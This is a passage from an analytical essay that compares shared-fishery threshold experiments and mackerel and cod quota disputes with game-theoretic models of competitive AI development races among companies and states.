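The follow-up suggests that the cost of staying safe can matter as much as knowing the threshold. All 25 groups reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, which required half of their money, but only 64% reached a known threshold of 150, which required three quarters. At the lower level, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions.

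### When a feared threshold increases restraint

People who fish for a living behaved differently from the students in Germany. Schill and Rocha (2019), in *Uncertainty can help protect local commons in the face of climate change*, ran a game with 256 small-scale fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared an imaginary stock of up to 50 fish. In each round the players could talk before each privately chose how many fish to catch. Afterwards they learned the size of the stock but not how many fish each player had caught.

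For six rounds there was no threshold. Some groups then learned that a change in the climate had made the stock much less productive whenever it fell below 28 fish. Other groups learned only that this might happen. Some of these were told the chance was 50%, and others that it was somewhere between 10% and 90%. The remaining groups continued without a threshold.

The typical stock was 27 fish in groups with no threshold, 29 in groups with a certain threshold, and 31 in groups with either kind of uncertain threshold. Five of the 16 groups without a threshold wiped out the stock, but none of the 16 groups with the vaguest odds did. Directly comparing stock sizes between those two sets of groups gives weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.08). After adjusting for community and for how each group had played earlier, Schill and Rocha estimated a difference of 7.6 fish, which is much less likely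 to be due to chance.

This contradicts Barrett's theory less directly than it may seem to. The fishers didn't know whether there was a threshold, but they knew where it would be if there was one, so any group that wanted to be safe could aim to keep 28 fish. Schill and Rocha also compared uncertain thresholds with no threshold, whereas the experiments in Germany compared them with a known threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which an uncertain threshold led to more cooperation than no threshold. An uncertain threshold can therefore lead to more cooperation than no threshold and still lead to less than a known one.

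The Colombian groups with the vaguest odds kept about five more fish than those with a certain threshold, after the same kind of adjustment, and this result is harder to explain. Schill and Rocha suggest that when the stock fell unexpectedly, players unsure about the threshold could blame the climate instead of each other, so they continued to trust one another. The communities also differed widely. In one, 25% of the groups let the stock fall below 28, and in another 90% did.

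*Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds* (Schill and Rocha, 2023) concludes that working out the exact odds is less important than telling people what might have a threshold and what would happen if they crossed it. Lindahl, Crépin and Schill (2016) found that fear of a threshold can make people who share a resource more careful. *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) notes that knowing about a threshold has helped groups in earlier experiments, but that such knowledge is often ambiguous in practice.

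Fear can restrain competitors even when they don't know where the threshold is, as the economist Florian Diekert showed in a 2017 theoretical paper. The prospects for cooperation are better if competitors start from a level they know to be safe and would put that safety at risk by going further. In Barrett's game, by contrast, players who do nothing are certain to lose, so they have to pay for their safety.

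Suppose two fleets each catch 50,000 tonnes a year, and experience has shown that their total of 100,000 is safe. The stock would collapse for good at some level within the next 40,000 tonnes, with every level equally likely. A fleet that adds 1,000 tonnes raises its income by 2% but runs a 2.5% risk of losing all of it, so it holds back. If the threshold could be anywhere in the next 100,000 tonnes, the same step carries a 1% risk, and the fleet goes ahead. Ten fleets that catch 10,000 tonnes each would go ahead in both cases, because the step raises a small fleet's income by 10%.

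If each fleet sets its catch once, choosing the best response to what the others do, the chance of collapse is:

| Fleets sharing the safe catch | Threshold in the next 40,000 tonnes | Threshold in the next 100,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% |
| 10 | 68% | 82% |

As in the chip game, a fleet holds back if the range of possible thresholds is narrow compared with what it stands to lose. One of ten fleets stands to lose only a tenth of the safe catch, whereas a sole owner would lose all of it. Dannenberg and colleagues mention an earlier theory with a similar result, in which more uncertainty about the threshold raises contributions if what the players are protecting is valuable enough and lowers them otherwise.

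Even Portugal, which had the largest catch of northern cod in 1968, took only about a fifth of the total. By this reasoning, few of the countries fishing there had enough at stake to limit their catch. A fleet also has no reason to limit its catch if it expects its rivals to destroy the stock anyway.

### From students to AI companies and states

The students who played Dannenberg and colleagues' game earned about €13 on average. Small stakes may make people careless or generous, but the size of the loss relative to the cost of avoiding it matters more. In the chip game, disaster cost a player €15 and a full set of chips cost €11. People who fear a loss of control over AI think it could kill everyone. If all the competitors believed that, they would be like players with far more than €95 to lose, and according to Barrett's theory, they could cooperate even with a very uncertain threshold.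 So the experiments do not show that AI companies are bound to fail at cooperating.

But each competitor acts on the loss it expects. A company that sees only a one-in-ten chance that a danger threshold exists would need the loss to be ten times as large to have the same reason to hold back as a company certain that one exists. The students knew that the threshold was real, how much they would lose by crossing it and how wide the range was. AI companies and governments disagree about all three. Their situation is closer to the ambiguous version of Dannenberg and colleagues' game, in which the groups did worst, although even those players knew the highest and lowest possible thresholds.

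The Colombian experiment offers some hope. The fishers did not need to be sure the threshold existed, because they had a definite number to aim for. An agreed limit on some measure of AI capability could serve the same purpose, even if nobody was certain danger began there. But the limit would have to be believable. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set their threshold because nobody would have believed one chosen by politicians.

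Equal players are a poor model of AI racing. A leading company has a valuable business to protect, while a company or state that is behind has less to lose and may gain more by catching up, like the small fleets in the example. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which the threshold was known but the players were unequal. For the first three rounds, a computer made three players pay in the maximum and the other three nothing, which left the second group richer. When the players could then choose how much to pay, the richer ones still paid much less, which put the whole group at risk. Groups did much better if they could exchange pledges, but in the chip game pledges became unreliable once the threshold was uncertain.

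Most of the students played with strangers and could not punish anyone who broke a promise. AI companies and states will deal with each other for years and can retaliate, which should make cooperation easier for them. But rival AI developers can hide how fast they are going, while Hurlstone and colleagues' players saw exactly what everyone had contributed after each round. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

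The experiments are most informative about research that would narrow the range of possible danger thresholds, and they suggest that such research might change nothing for a long time. The range of 135 to 165 chips was 70% narrower than the range of 100 to 200, but no group avoided disaster with either. The early-warning experiments also suggest that a precise warning may come too late.

All the experiments assume that the players' efforts add up, so one player can make up for what another fails to do. This assumption fits a fishery, where the effect on the stock depends on the total catch. It fits AI less well if one company can build a dangerous system however careful the others are.

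## When one competitor alone can cross the threshold

Most economic models of AI racing assume that the most advanced or least careful developer sets the risk for everyone. One competitor's restraint then achieves less than it would in a fishery, where every fleet's catch depletes the stock. But the same models suggest that competitors will hold back if the danger is large enough and each can see the others holding back.

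### More fleets, fewer fish

In the simplest textbook game, several equal fleets share a stock, and each decides how much effort to put into fishing, meaning roughly how many boats it sends out and for how long. Each fleet picks the effort that earns it the most, given what the others are doing. If there are N fleets, their combined effort comes to this share of what open access would bring:

N/(N + 1)

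The share rises with N because each fleet bears a smaller part of the damage it does. Suppose boats fishing the invented stock from Schaefer's curve only break even once it is down to 200,000 tonnes:

| Fleets | Share of open-access effort | Stock settles at (tonnes) | Combined yearly profit (in tonnes of fish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 600,000 | 64,000 |
| 2 | 67% | 467,000 | 57,000 |
| 3 | 75% | 400,000 | 48,000 |
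| 10 | 91% | 273,000 | 21,000 |
| Open access | 100% | 200,000 | 0 |

When one fleet stops fishing, the others expand, but the stock always grows at least a little. If one of two fleets stops, the stock grows from 467,000 to 600,000 tonnes. If one of ten stops, the other nine replace nine tenths of its effort, and the stock grows by only about 7,000 tonnes.

When the danger depends only on how far the most advanced competitor has gone, a competitor behind the leader does not change it by stopping. If the leader stops, the danger does not grow until the runner-up catches up, so a leader six months ahead can delay further danger by at most six months.

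The two cases can overlap. In the late 1980s Canada's fleet was large enough to overfish northern cod alone. And people might lose control of AI gradually, by giving too much power to many ordinary systems. The total use of AI would then matter more than the most advanced system, a possibility the race models leave out.

### The boldest competitor sets the risk

Polborn's model has four parts:

1. Each player chooses a level x, which measures how much its AI may do without supervision. A higher x makes the AI more useful and more dangerous.
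2. Nobody knows the threshold. F(x) is the probability that it lies at or below x.
3. If the highest x that anyone has chosen reaches the threshold, every player suffers a catastrophe worth −1.
4. Otherwise the players compete for a prize. Winning is worth π and losing is worth 0.

A player's expected payoff is

(1 − F) × (x<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> / sum of all players' x<sup>α</sup>) × π − F

Here F is the probability of catastrophe at the highest x, and the fraction is the player's chance of winning the contest. The contest sensitivity, α, determines how much a small advantage helps. When α is zero, every player has the same chance of winning, and when it is very high, the player with the highest x almost always wins.

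A player below the highest x can match it and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk. So in equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own choice, all players choose the same x.

Suppose there are two rivals, the gain from victory equals the loss from catastrophe (π = 1), and α is 12. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2, and neither rival can go beyond 1.9. If both stay at 1, there is no danger and each has an expected payoff of 0.5.

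But a rival that moves to 1.1 raises its chance of winning the contest from 50% to 76%, while creating a 10% chance of catastrophe. Its expected payoff rises to 0.58, and the other's falls to 0.12. If the other follows, each gets 0.35, and each can again gain by going a little further. This incentive disappears only when both reach 4/3, where the chance of catastrophe is one in three and each rival's expected payoff is 0.

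That is the safest equilibrium. Every higher level is also an equilibrium, including 1.9, where the chance of catastrophe is 90%, because a player that lowers its level alone loses the contest without making anyone safer. Polborn thinks players would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium, and notes that it is the only one if they move in turn.

The player who values winning most determines the result. If both rivals value winning at only 0.2, they stay at 1 and run no risk. If one values it at 0.2 and the other at 1, both end up at 4/3 or beyond. The player who values it less then expects a loss of 0.27, but could not lower the risk by holding back alone.

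Polborn's example of extreme caution is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When Compton first heard that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In Polborn's model, Compton would value victory at zero. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance of disaster was below about three in a million. Polborn calls such precision fantasy because the atmosphere would either ignite or not, and the question was whether the physicists had the right model.

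The example's outcome depends heavily on α being 12. If α were 6 or less, both rivals would stay at 1. At 6, a player that is 10% ahead wins 64% of the time. Polborn proves that if α is high enough, everyone goes to the limit, even for a prize that is tiny compared with the catastrophe. He does not estimate α for AI, which would be hard because nobody knows how much a small lead in AI is worth.

### Whether more rivals make the race worse

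In a fishery, more fleets mean fewer fish. Polborn argues that his race works the other way round and that two rivals are the worst case. He gets this from a condition that has to hold before players will stop at x:

(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε(x)

The left side measures the temptation to go slightly further. The right side, ε(x), is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%. As N grows, the temptation shrinks because a small step is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, but the fear of catastrophe hardly shrinks. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die", whereas one of ten fleets bears only a tenth of the damage it does to the stock.

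With the same numbers as before, the left side is 2 for two or three rivals, 1.8 for four and 0.98 for ten. At the safe level, ε is 1, so ten rivals meet the condition and seem likely to stay at that level.

But the condition only rules out small steps. If one of the ten leaps from 1 to 1.2, its chance of winning the contest rises from 10% to 50%. Even with a 20% chance of catastrophe, its expected payoff doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Polborn's Proposition 2 gives the full test, which is that no step of any size should pay. The two tests give these chances of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium:

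| Rivals | Small steps only | Steps of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 0% | 14% |

Ten rivals are still safer than two here, but that depends on where the threshold might be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it lies just above 1 and a 70% chance that it is out of everyone's reach. With two rivals, a player that leaps to 1.9 almost certainly wins the contest, but its expected payoff is only 0.40, so it prefers to stay at 1 and get 0.50. With ten rivals, staying at 1 is worth only 0.10 to each player, so one leaps, the others follow, and all of them face a 30% chance of catastrophe. Polborn's proof that extra rivals never add to the danger relies on the small-step condition, so it does not cover cases like this. Compton's problem was of this kind, because the danger the physicists faced was either very close or nonexistent.

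*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn wrote with two colleagues a year later, ranks the cases the other way. In this paper, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk rises. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes AGI riskier depends on the number of firms. Mergers can help in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public developer.

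The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what a player gives up by being cautious. In the 2025 model, caution carries no direct penalty and only weakens a player in the contest. In the 2026 model, it uses up resources that could have gone into speed. Safety testing does take researchers and computing power, so the 2026 assumption seems closer to what AI companies face, and under that assumption the race behaves more like a fishery.

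### When rivals can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination should be hard.

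In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each stops, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is advancing, and it ends both firms' profits for good. This amounts to an unknown threshold, since any level a firm has already passed has turned out to be safe.

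Suppose one firm has stopped. The other continues until the percentage that another month of development would add to its profit falls below that month's risk of disaster. For example, it continues if the month would add 3% to its profit and carry a 2% chance of disaster.

At some point, then, a firm would want to stop if its equally advanced rival did. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither goes past that point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and prefer to stop too, so stopping first does not let the rival get ahead. The firms also never stop earlier than a monopolist would. If a rival's progress makes no difference to the percentage a firm gains by advancing, these two limits are the same, and competition adds no risk.

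The result depends on firms learning quickly when a rival stops. Otherwise, both may race until disaster strikes. It also depends on trust, which Fudenberg and Koh model by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. When the suspicion is strong, the firms always race to disaster, and when it is weak, two rational firms almost never do. In between, either can happen, and better monitoring can make matters worse because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Only very fast monitoring fixes this problem.

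In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and start again while the safety threshold keeps rising. A pause then works somewhat like a fishing moratorium, except that safety advances at the same rate however far the firms have overshot. Systems already ahead of safety stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up.

Suppose a firm at full speed adds 30% a year to its profit, its rival's progress takes away 20%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Going beyond safety carries the same yearly risk of disaster no matter how far the firms go.

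Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. When the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, racing is worth it for both, and pacing cannot last. When the risk is above 15%, a firm with a lead would slow down even if its rival kept racing. It would give up half of its own 30%, but because it alone sets the risk, both firms would be safe until the rival caught up. Between 5% and 15%, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the two cutoffs would drop to 2% and 6%.

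Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a new model only when the company deploys it, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. With the numbers above and a risk of 10% a year, firms that discount future profits by 20% a year can sustain pacing as long as the delay before rivals see the model is under about four years. With a risk of 6%, the limit is about eight months. Delays of several months are plausible, so secrecy could matter if the risk is near the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting outside evaluators in the companies, which would shorten the delay.

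This version assumes that a model creates no danger until the company deploys it. If a loss of control could begin inside a company, these figures would understate how bad a long delay is. Both papers also assume two identical firms that know how large the risk is and care only about their own profits. If firms also cared about what a disaster would do to everyone else, pacing would be easier.

### The dispute over the prisoners' dilemma

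People who oppose stopping alone argue that a company or country that does so hands the lead to a rival, perhaps a less careful one. This argument is strong when the risk depends only on the competitor that has gone furthest. A fleet that stays in port at least leaves some extra fish in the water, but an AI company that stops while a rival goes on may not reduce the danger at all, and may increase it if the rival is less careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the motive of keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead "benevolent preemption" and finds it in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

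*AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay in Time, argues that one side in an ordinary arms race can at least get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. It compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person starts to sprint, thinking that someone else would otherwise sprint less carefully.

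Both sides can be right, depending on how bad the catastrophe is. Take a case with two developers who each decide once whether to deploy an AI system. Deploying costs 10, the winner's prize is 30, and there is an 80% chance that the system is safe. If it is not, each developer loses 100. If both deploy, each pays the cost and has half a chance of winning, while the danger stays the same. The payoffs to one developer are:

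| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −20 |
| **Deploy** | −6 | −18 |

This is a coordination game, because waiting is better if the rival waits and deploying is better if the rival deploys. If the catastrophe cost each developer only 40, the payoffs would be different:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −8 |
| **Deploy** | 6 | −6 |

Each competitor now does better by deploying, whatever the rival does, though both would be better off if both waited. This makes the game a prisoners' dilemma. The game changes at a cost of 70. A 2025 RAND model has a similar switch. As Tan summarizes it, safe development can become stable once the cost of a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

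Tan disagrees that a larger catastrophe would restrain a developer that is already racing. He compares the developer that deploys first with the one left behind. With the numbers in the first table, the one that deploys first expects −6 and the one left behind expects −20. Both figures include the same expected loss of 20 from catastrophe, so that loss doesn't affect the 14-point advantage of going first. If the loss from catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the figures would be −186 and −200, and the advantage would still be 14.

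By this reasoning, a developer deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 12.5, while a developer with no rival would wait until it was worth 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from the catastrophe were 1,000, the region would run from 12.5 to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which developers act against their own interests.

The cancellation is correct if the rival is about to deploy anyway. Tan assumes that it is, and says his model describes a race already under way. But a developer that expects its rival to wait should compare −6 with 0, and then the catastrophe counts in full. Tan's comparison also leaves out what both sides could gain from extra time, even though safety improves with time in his own model. He uses only the right-hand column of the first table, while the RAND model uses both. Which column a developer is in depends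 on what it can find out about its rival, which is why monitoring is so important in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

The third premise of the comparison with fisheries is that each competitor gains by going further. For AI, this holds if the rival is also going further or if the danger is modest. It fails if the danger is large and the rival is holding back, because a developer that kills everyone also kills itself. So if the fourth premise is true, and the damage falls on everyone, it weakens the third premise for AI in a way it does not for fisheries.

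However, each developer acts on its own estimate of the danger. If one of the two developers in the first table believed that the system was 99% safe, it would expect to gain 18.7 by deploying alone. It would deploy regardless of what its rival did, and a cautious rival that knew this would face the payoffs in the right-hand column. Disagreement about the risk can therefore start a race that neither side would start if both were worried. The Time essay adds that the researchers and investors making these decisions might care a great deal whether Meta beat Microsoft, even though most people would hardly care.

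All these models assume the fourth premise, but a loss of control that crippled one country's power grid would hurt some competitors far more than others. Tan mentions unequal exposure as a limitation and leaves it for later work.

### Whether a warning shot would help

Tan predicts, contrary to what many people expect, that a serious but survivable AI accident, a "Chernobyl moment", would not make competitors more careful unless it led governments to change what the competitors stand to gain or lose. An accident would persuade developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but in his model the size of the catastrophe cancels out.

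An accident that makes a catastrophe look worse could even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% chance. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, preventing the rival from deploying its system adds 10 units to the value of going first. If an accident convinces the developer that a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm, it adds 20.

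But an accident could also teach developers that their systems are less likely to be safe, and this effect does not cancel out, because a developer wins no prize if its system is unsafe. In the example, developers that lowered their estimate of the chance of safety from 80% to 30% would wait until the prize was worth 33, so they would no longer deploy for a prize of 30. They would still deploy if they lowered it only to 40%. Tan's model therefore supports the claim that learning how bad a catastrophe would be does not deter a developer that is sure its rival will deploy, which is narrower than his prediction.

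Tan recommends two changes, liability and sharing the prize. Under liability, a developer would pay a deposit before deploying and forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To match the interests of both players, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a catastrophe, which he admits nobody could afford if the catastrophe were global. Alternatively, the loser could get a share of the prize. In the example, a 40% share would make developers wait until the prize was worth 62.5, the point at which deploying is worthwhile for the two of them together.

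The first collapse of northern cod was a kind of warning shot. Canada then took over the fishing grounds, which changed who was competing for the fish, as Tan would recommend, but did not prevent the second collapse.

### An AI race in the laboratory

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and matched them in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, many times what a player could earn in a round.

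Choosing Unsafe raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out the player's earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and those who were more willing to gamble in a separate test did not choose it more often. These results are less surprising given that, in a race of nine rounds (the average length), a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries only a 10% risk even in the most dangerous version.

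They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just played Safe and was level with the rival, this would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Being ahead did not have this effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe.

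These patterns came from a search made after the main predictions had failed, so they need testing in a new experiment. The response to a rival's last move is the more believable of the two, since people in repeated prisoners' dilemmas often copy each other in the same way. It also fits the idea that developers race mainly because they expect their rivals to. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment didn't test whether people would hold back to prevent a disaster that would also ruin their rival.

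## Limits that were exceeded and limits that held

Even if scientists could tell competitors exactly what limit was safe, the competitors would still have to divide it up and keep to it. Each year, the countries that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic all receive the same scientific limit on their combined catch. Since 2010 they have exceeded it by an average of 39%, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). Norway and Russia have kept much closer to the scientific limit for cod in the Barents Sea, even since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

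### One mackerel limit and seven quotas

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) is the intergovernmental body that advises on fishing in the region. Six coastal states have mackerel in their waters: the EU (which negotiates as a single party), the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia fishes the same stock, mostly in international waters.

The main fishing countries used to set a joint catch limit for mackerel. That system broke down around 2009, as the fish spread north and west. Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008. The Faroese catch rose from about 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011. Since 2010 the countries have set their own quotas, and ICES has simply added them up. The figures below are in thousands of tonnes.

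| Year | Scientific advice | Sum of quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (expected) | 31% |
| 2026 | 174 | About 390 | About 397 (implied) | About 127% |
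| 2027 | 353 | Shares not agreed | | |

The 2026 figures are rough. The coastal states' quotas came to about 323,000 tonnes, and Russia set itself another 67,548. The catch is an inference from two reports about the advice for 2027. Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, reports that the new advice is 102% higher, while NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) calls it an 11% cut. Both can be right if the first compares it with the advice for 2026 and the second with the expected catch. An 11% cut to 353,000 tonnes implies a 2026 catch of about 397,000. The conservation group WWF put the excess higher, at 143%, according to The Journal's *Do you like mackerel?*

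From 2019 to 2024 the fleets caught less each year than the quotas allowed, so the main problem was that governments set quotas that were too large in total, not that skippers broke the rules. The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* records that in October 2024 all six coastal states agreed on a total of 577,000 tonnes for 2025, as ICES had advised. The quotas for that year then added up to 32% more than the agreed total.

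Two other shared stocks, blue whiting and Atlanto-Scandian herring, have the same problem. Over ten years the countries caught 7.2 million tonnes more of these two species and mackerel combined than scientists advised, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck* (2026). These fisheries have lost the council's certification as sustainable.

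### Why countries agree on the total but not the shares

A country gives up nothing by agreeing to a total catch limit until it knows its own share. Suppose scientists advise a limit of 100,000 tonnes, and three countries believe they are entitled to 50%, 45% and 40% of it. All three can support the limit, but if each sets a quota that matches its claim, the quotas add up to 135,000 tonnes, and each country can blame the other two for the excess.

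A country that gives way could also lose fish in later years, because countries base their claims partly on past catches. Suppose two countries each catch 100,000 tonnes and scientists advise a total of 150,000. One country cuts its catch to 75,000 and the other doesn't change its catch. If a later agreement divides the stock according to recent catches, the country that made the cut gets 43% instead of half. With a limit of 150,000 tonnes, it loses almost 11,000 tonnes a year for as long as the agreement lasts.

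In Baird Maritime's *Europeche highlights critical need for mackerel sharing arrangement*, the EU fishing industry objects to rewarding a country's past overfishing with a bigger share. The industry has its own interest in the matter, since it proposes an emergency deal based on the old shares.

In December 2025 four of the six coastal states reached a deal without the EU and Greenland. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives Norway 28.24% of the total, the UK 25.36%, the Faroe Islands 13.35% and Iceland 12.50%. Their combined 79.45% leaves about a fifth for the EU, Greenland and Russia. The four states set the total for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes, although ICES had advised 174,357.

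The EU had initially adopted the 70% cut that ICES advised. Another round of talks in early March 2026 made no progress, and on 30 March, little more than three months after adopting that cut, the EU switched to a 48% cut, which matched the four states' total. In a letter to an industry advisory body, the European Commission (2026) explained that it wanted "a level playing field" and did not want to put EU fishers at a disadvantage.

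The Commission's letter puts the coastal states' quotas at about 108% of the new total, before counting Russia. If the four states kept to their shares, the EU and Greenland must have claimed about 29% between them. The Commission complains that Norway and the UK gave themselves much larger shares than they had in 2020 and now expect the EU to accept less than its historical share. It wants Norway and the UK to cut back instead.

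### Why mackerel is an imperfect test of Barrett's theory

Scott Barrett argues that competitors can cooperate when they know where a dangerous threshold lies. The mackerel record does not contradict him, even though everyone received the same limit and the catch still exceeded it, because disaster does not strike when catches pass that limit. For 2026, ICES chose the catch that would give the stock an even chance of being above its limit reference point in 2027. That point, 3.07 million tonnes of spawning fish, is the smallest spawning stock that has produced plenty of young fish in the past.

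ICES estimated how the risk would change with the catch:

| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is below the limit reference point in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 174,357 | 50% |
| 299,010 | 57% |
| 435,390 | 65% |
| 755,143 | 79% |

In the middle of this range, another 10,000 tonnes adds slightly more than half a percentage point to the risk. A country that gives up 10,000 tonnes bears the whole loss, while every country shares the small reduction in risk. This resembles the version of Barrett's game with an uncertain threshold, in which the students failed to cooperate.

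The advice was also open to dispute. It depended on how many young fish would join the stock, which the scientists who assess mackerel wanted to estimate from data since 2014. A second group, which drafts the final advice, used only data since 2017, when fewer young fish had appeared. This change lowered the advised catch from 299,010 tonnes to 174,357, according to the Pelagic Advisory Council (2026), an advisory body to the EU. The council accepted the lower figure but objected to how ICES reached it, while the four states chose the higher figure.

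Barrett and Dannenberg's players were identical, so they could split the cost equally. The countries that fish for mackerel have no obvious way to divide the catch. In 2024 Norway landed 250,186 tonnes and Greenland 14,789. The countries base their claims on old catches, recent catches and where the fish now swim, and each of these favours different countries.

The mackerel record does not show the effect of an uncertain limit separately from the effect of disputed shares. But the 2025 quotas suggest that disputes over shares were a serious problem by themselves, because all six coastal states had accepted the scientific total for that year.

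### The mackerel advice for 2027

ICES now estimates a spawning stock of 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit reference point. Ian Gatt, who chairs a group representing Scotland's mackerel industry, told Strong that the improvement "vindicates" the states that set the higher limit for 2026. But ICES had forecast the previous year that the 2026 spawning stock would be only 2.78 million tonnes even if nobody fished. The new estimate is 15% higher, so the higher catch limit cannot explain the improvement, which must come largely from young fish that ICES had not expected or from a revised view of the stock.

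Gatt has a better case against the advice itself. In Fish Focus' *Scottish mackerel fishermen slam catch advice for 2026*, he attributed the 70% cut to "bad assumptions and frankly guesswork", and the forecast does seem to have been too pessimistic. The states that ignored it were lucky that the error was in that direction. In the 1980s, Canada's scientists had been too optimistic about northern cod.

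In October 2026 the six coastal states agreed to follow the new advice of 352,938 tonnes but failed to agree on shares, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. They had done the same two years earlier, so the agreement is weak evidence that the 2027 catch will stay within the limit.

They have made more progress against Russia. In June members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, limited Russia to 1,495 tonnes there. Members may not refuel Russian boats that exceed this, or take fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also decided to close their ports to such boats, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Russia objected. Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reports that in November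 the other members outvoted it and set a 2027 limit of 1,765 tonnes, with penalties for exceeding it.

Excluding Russia would not bring the catch down to the advised level, because the other countries' quotas for 2026 already added up to 85% above the advised catch. Those countries are also not fully united, since the Faroese government plans to continue its yearly fisheries talks with Russia, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*.

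### Faroe Plateau cod

The Faroe Islands have another cod stock, on the Faroe Plateau. ICES advised a catch of 6,075 tonnes there for 2026 and 552 tonnes for 2027, a cut of 91%, the news site Local.fo reports. Boats were on course to land nearly 11,000 tonnes in 2026, about 80% above the advice for that year. A dispute between countries over shares cannot explain the excess, because the Faroes' own government controls the fishing on the plateau.

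Local boats reported good catches, so many fishers doubted that the stock was in trouble. Former fishermen suspect the cod move into deeper water that the surveys miss. One cites unusually large pebbles in cod stomachs as evidence. They also say that politicians ignored some earlier calls for deep cuts and that the stock grew back within a year or two.

Good catches can mean a stock is healthy, but trawlers' catch rates for northern cod stayed high while that stock shrank. The pebbles show at most where some fish had been feeding. The earlier recoveries are better evidence that the advice can be too pessimistic, but they do not show that heavy fishing was safe, because an overfished stock can recover after a few good years for young cod. The critics' complaint about independence is reasonable whichever view is right. The same institutions assess the stock and advise on the catch, and no one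 has formally studied the pebble findings.

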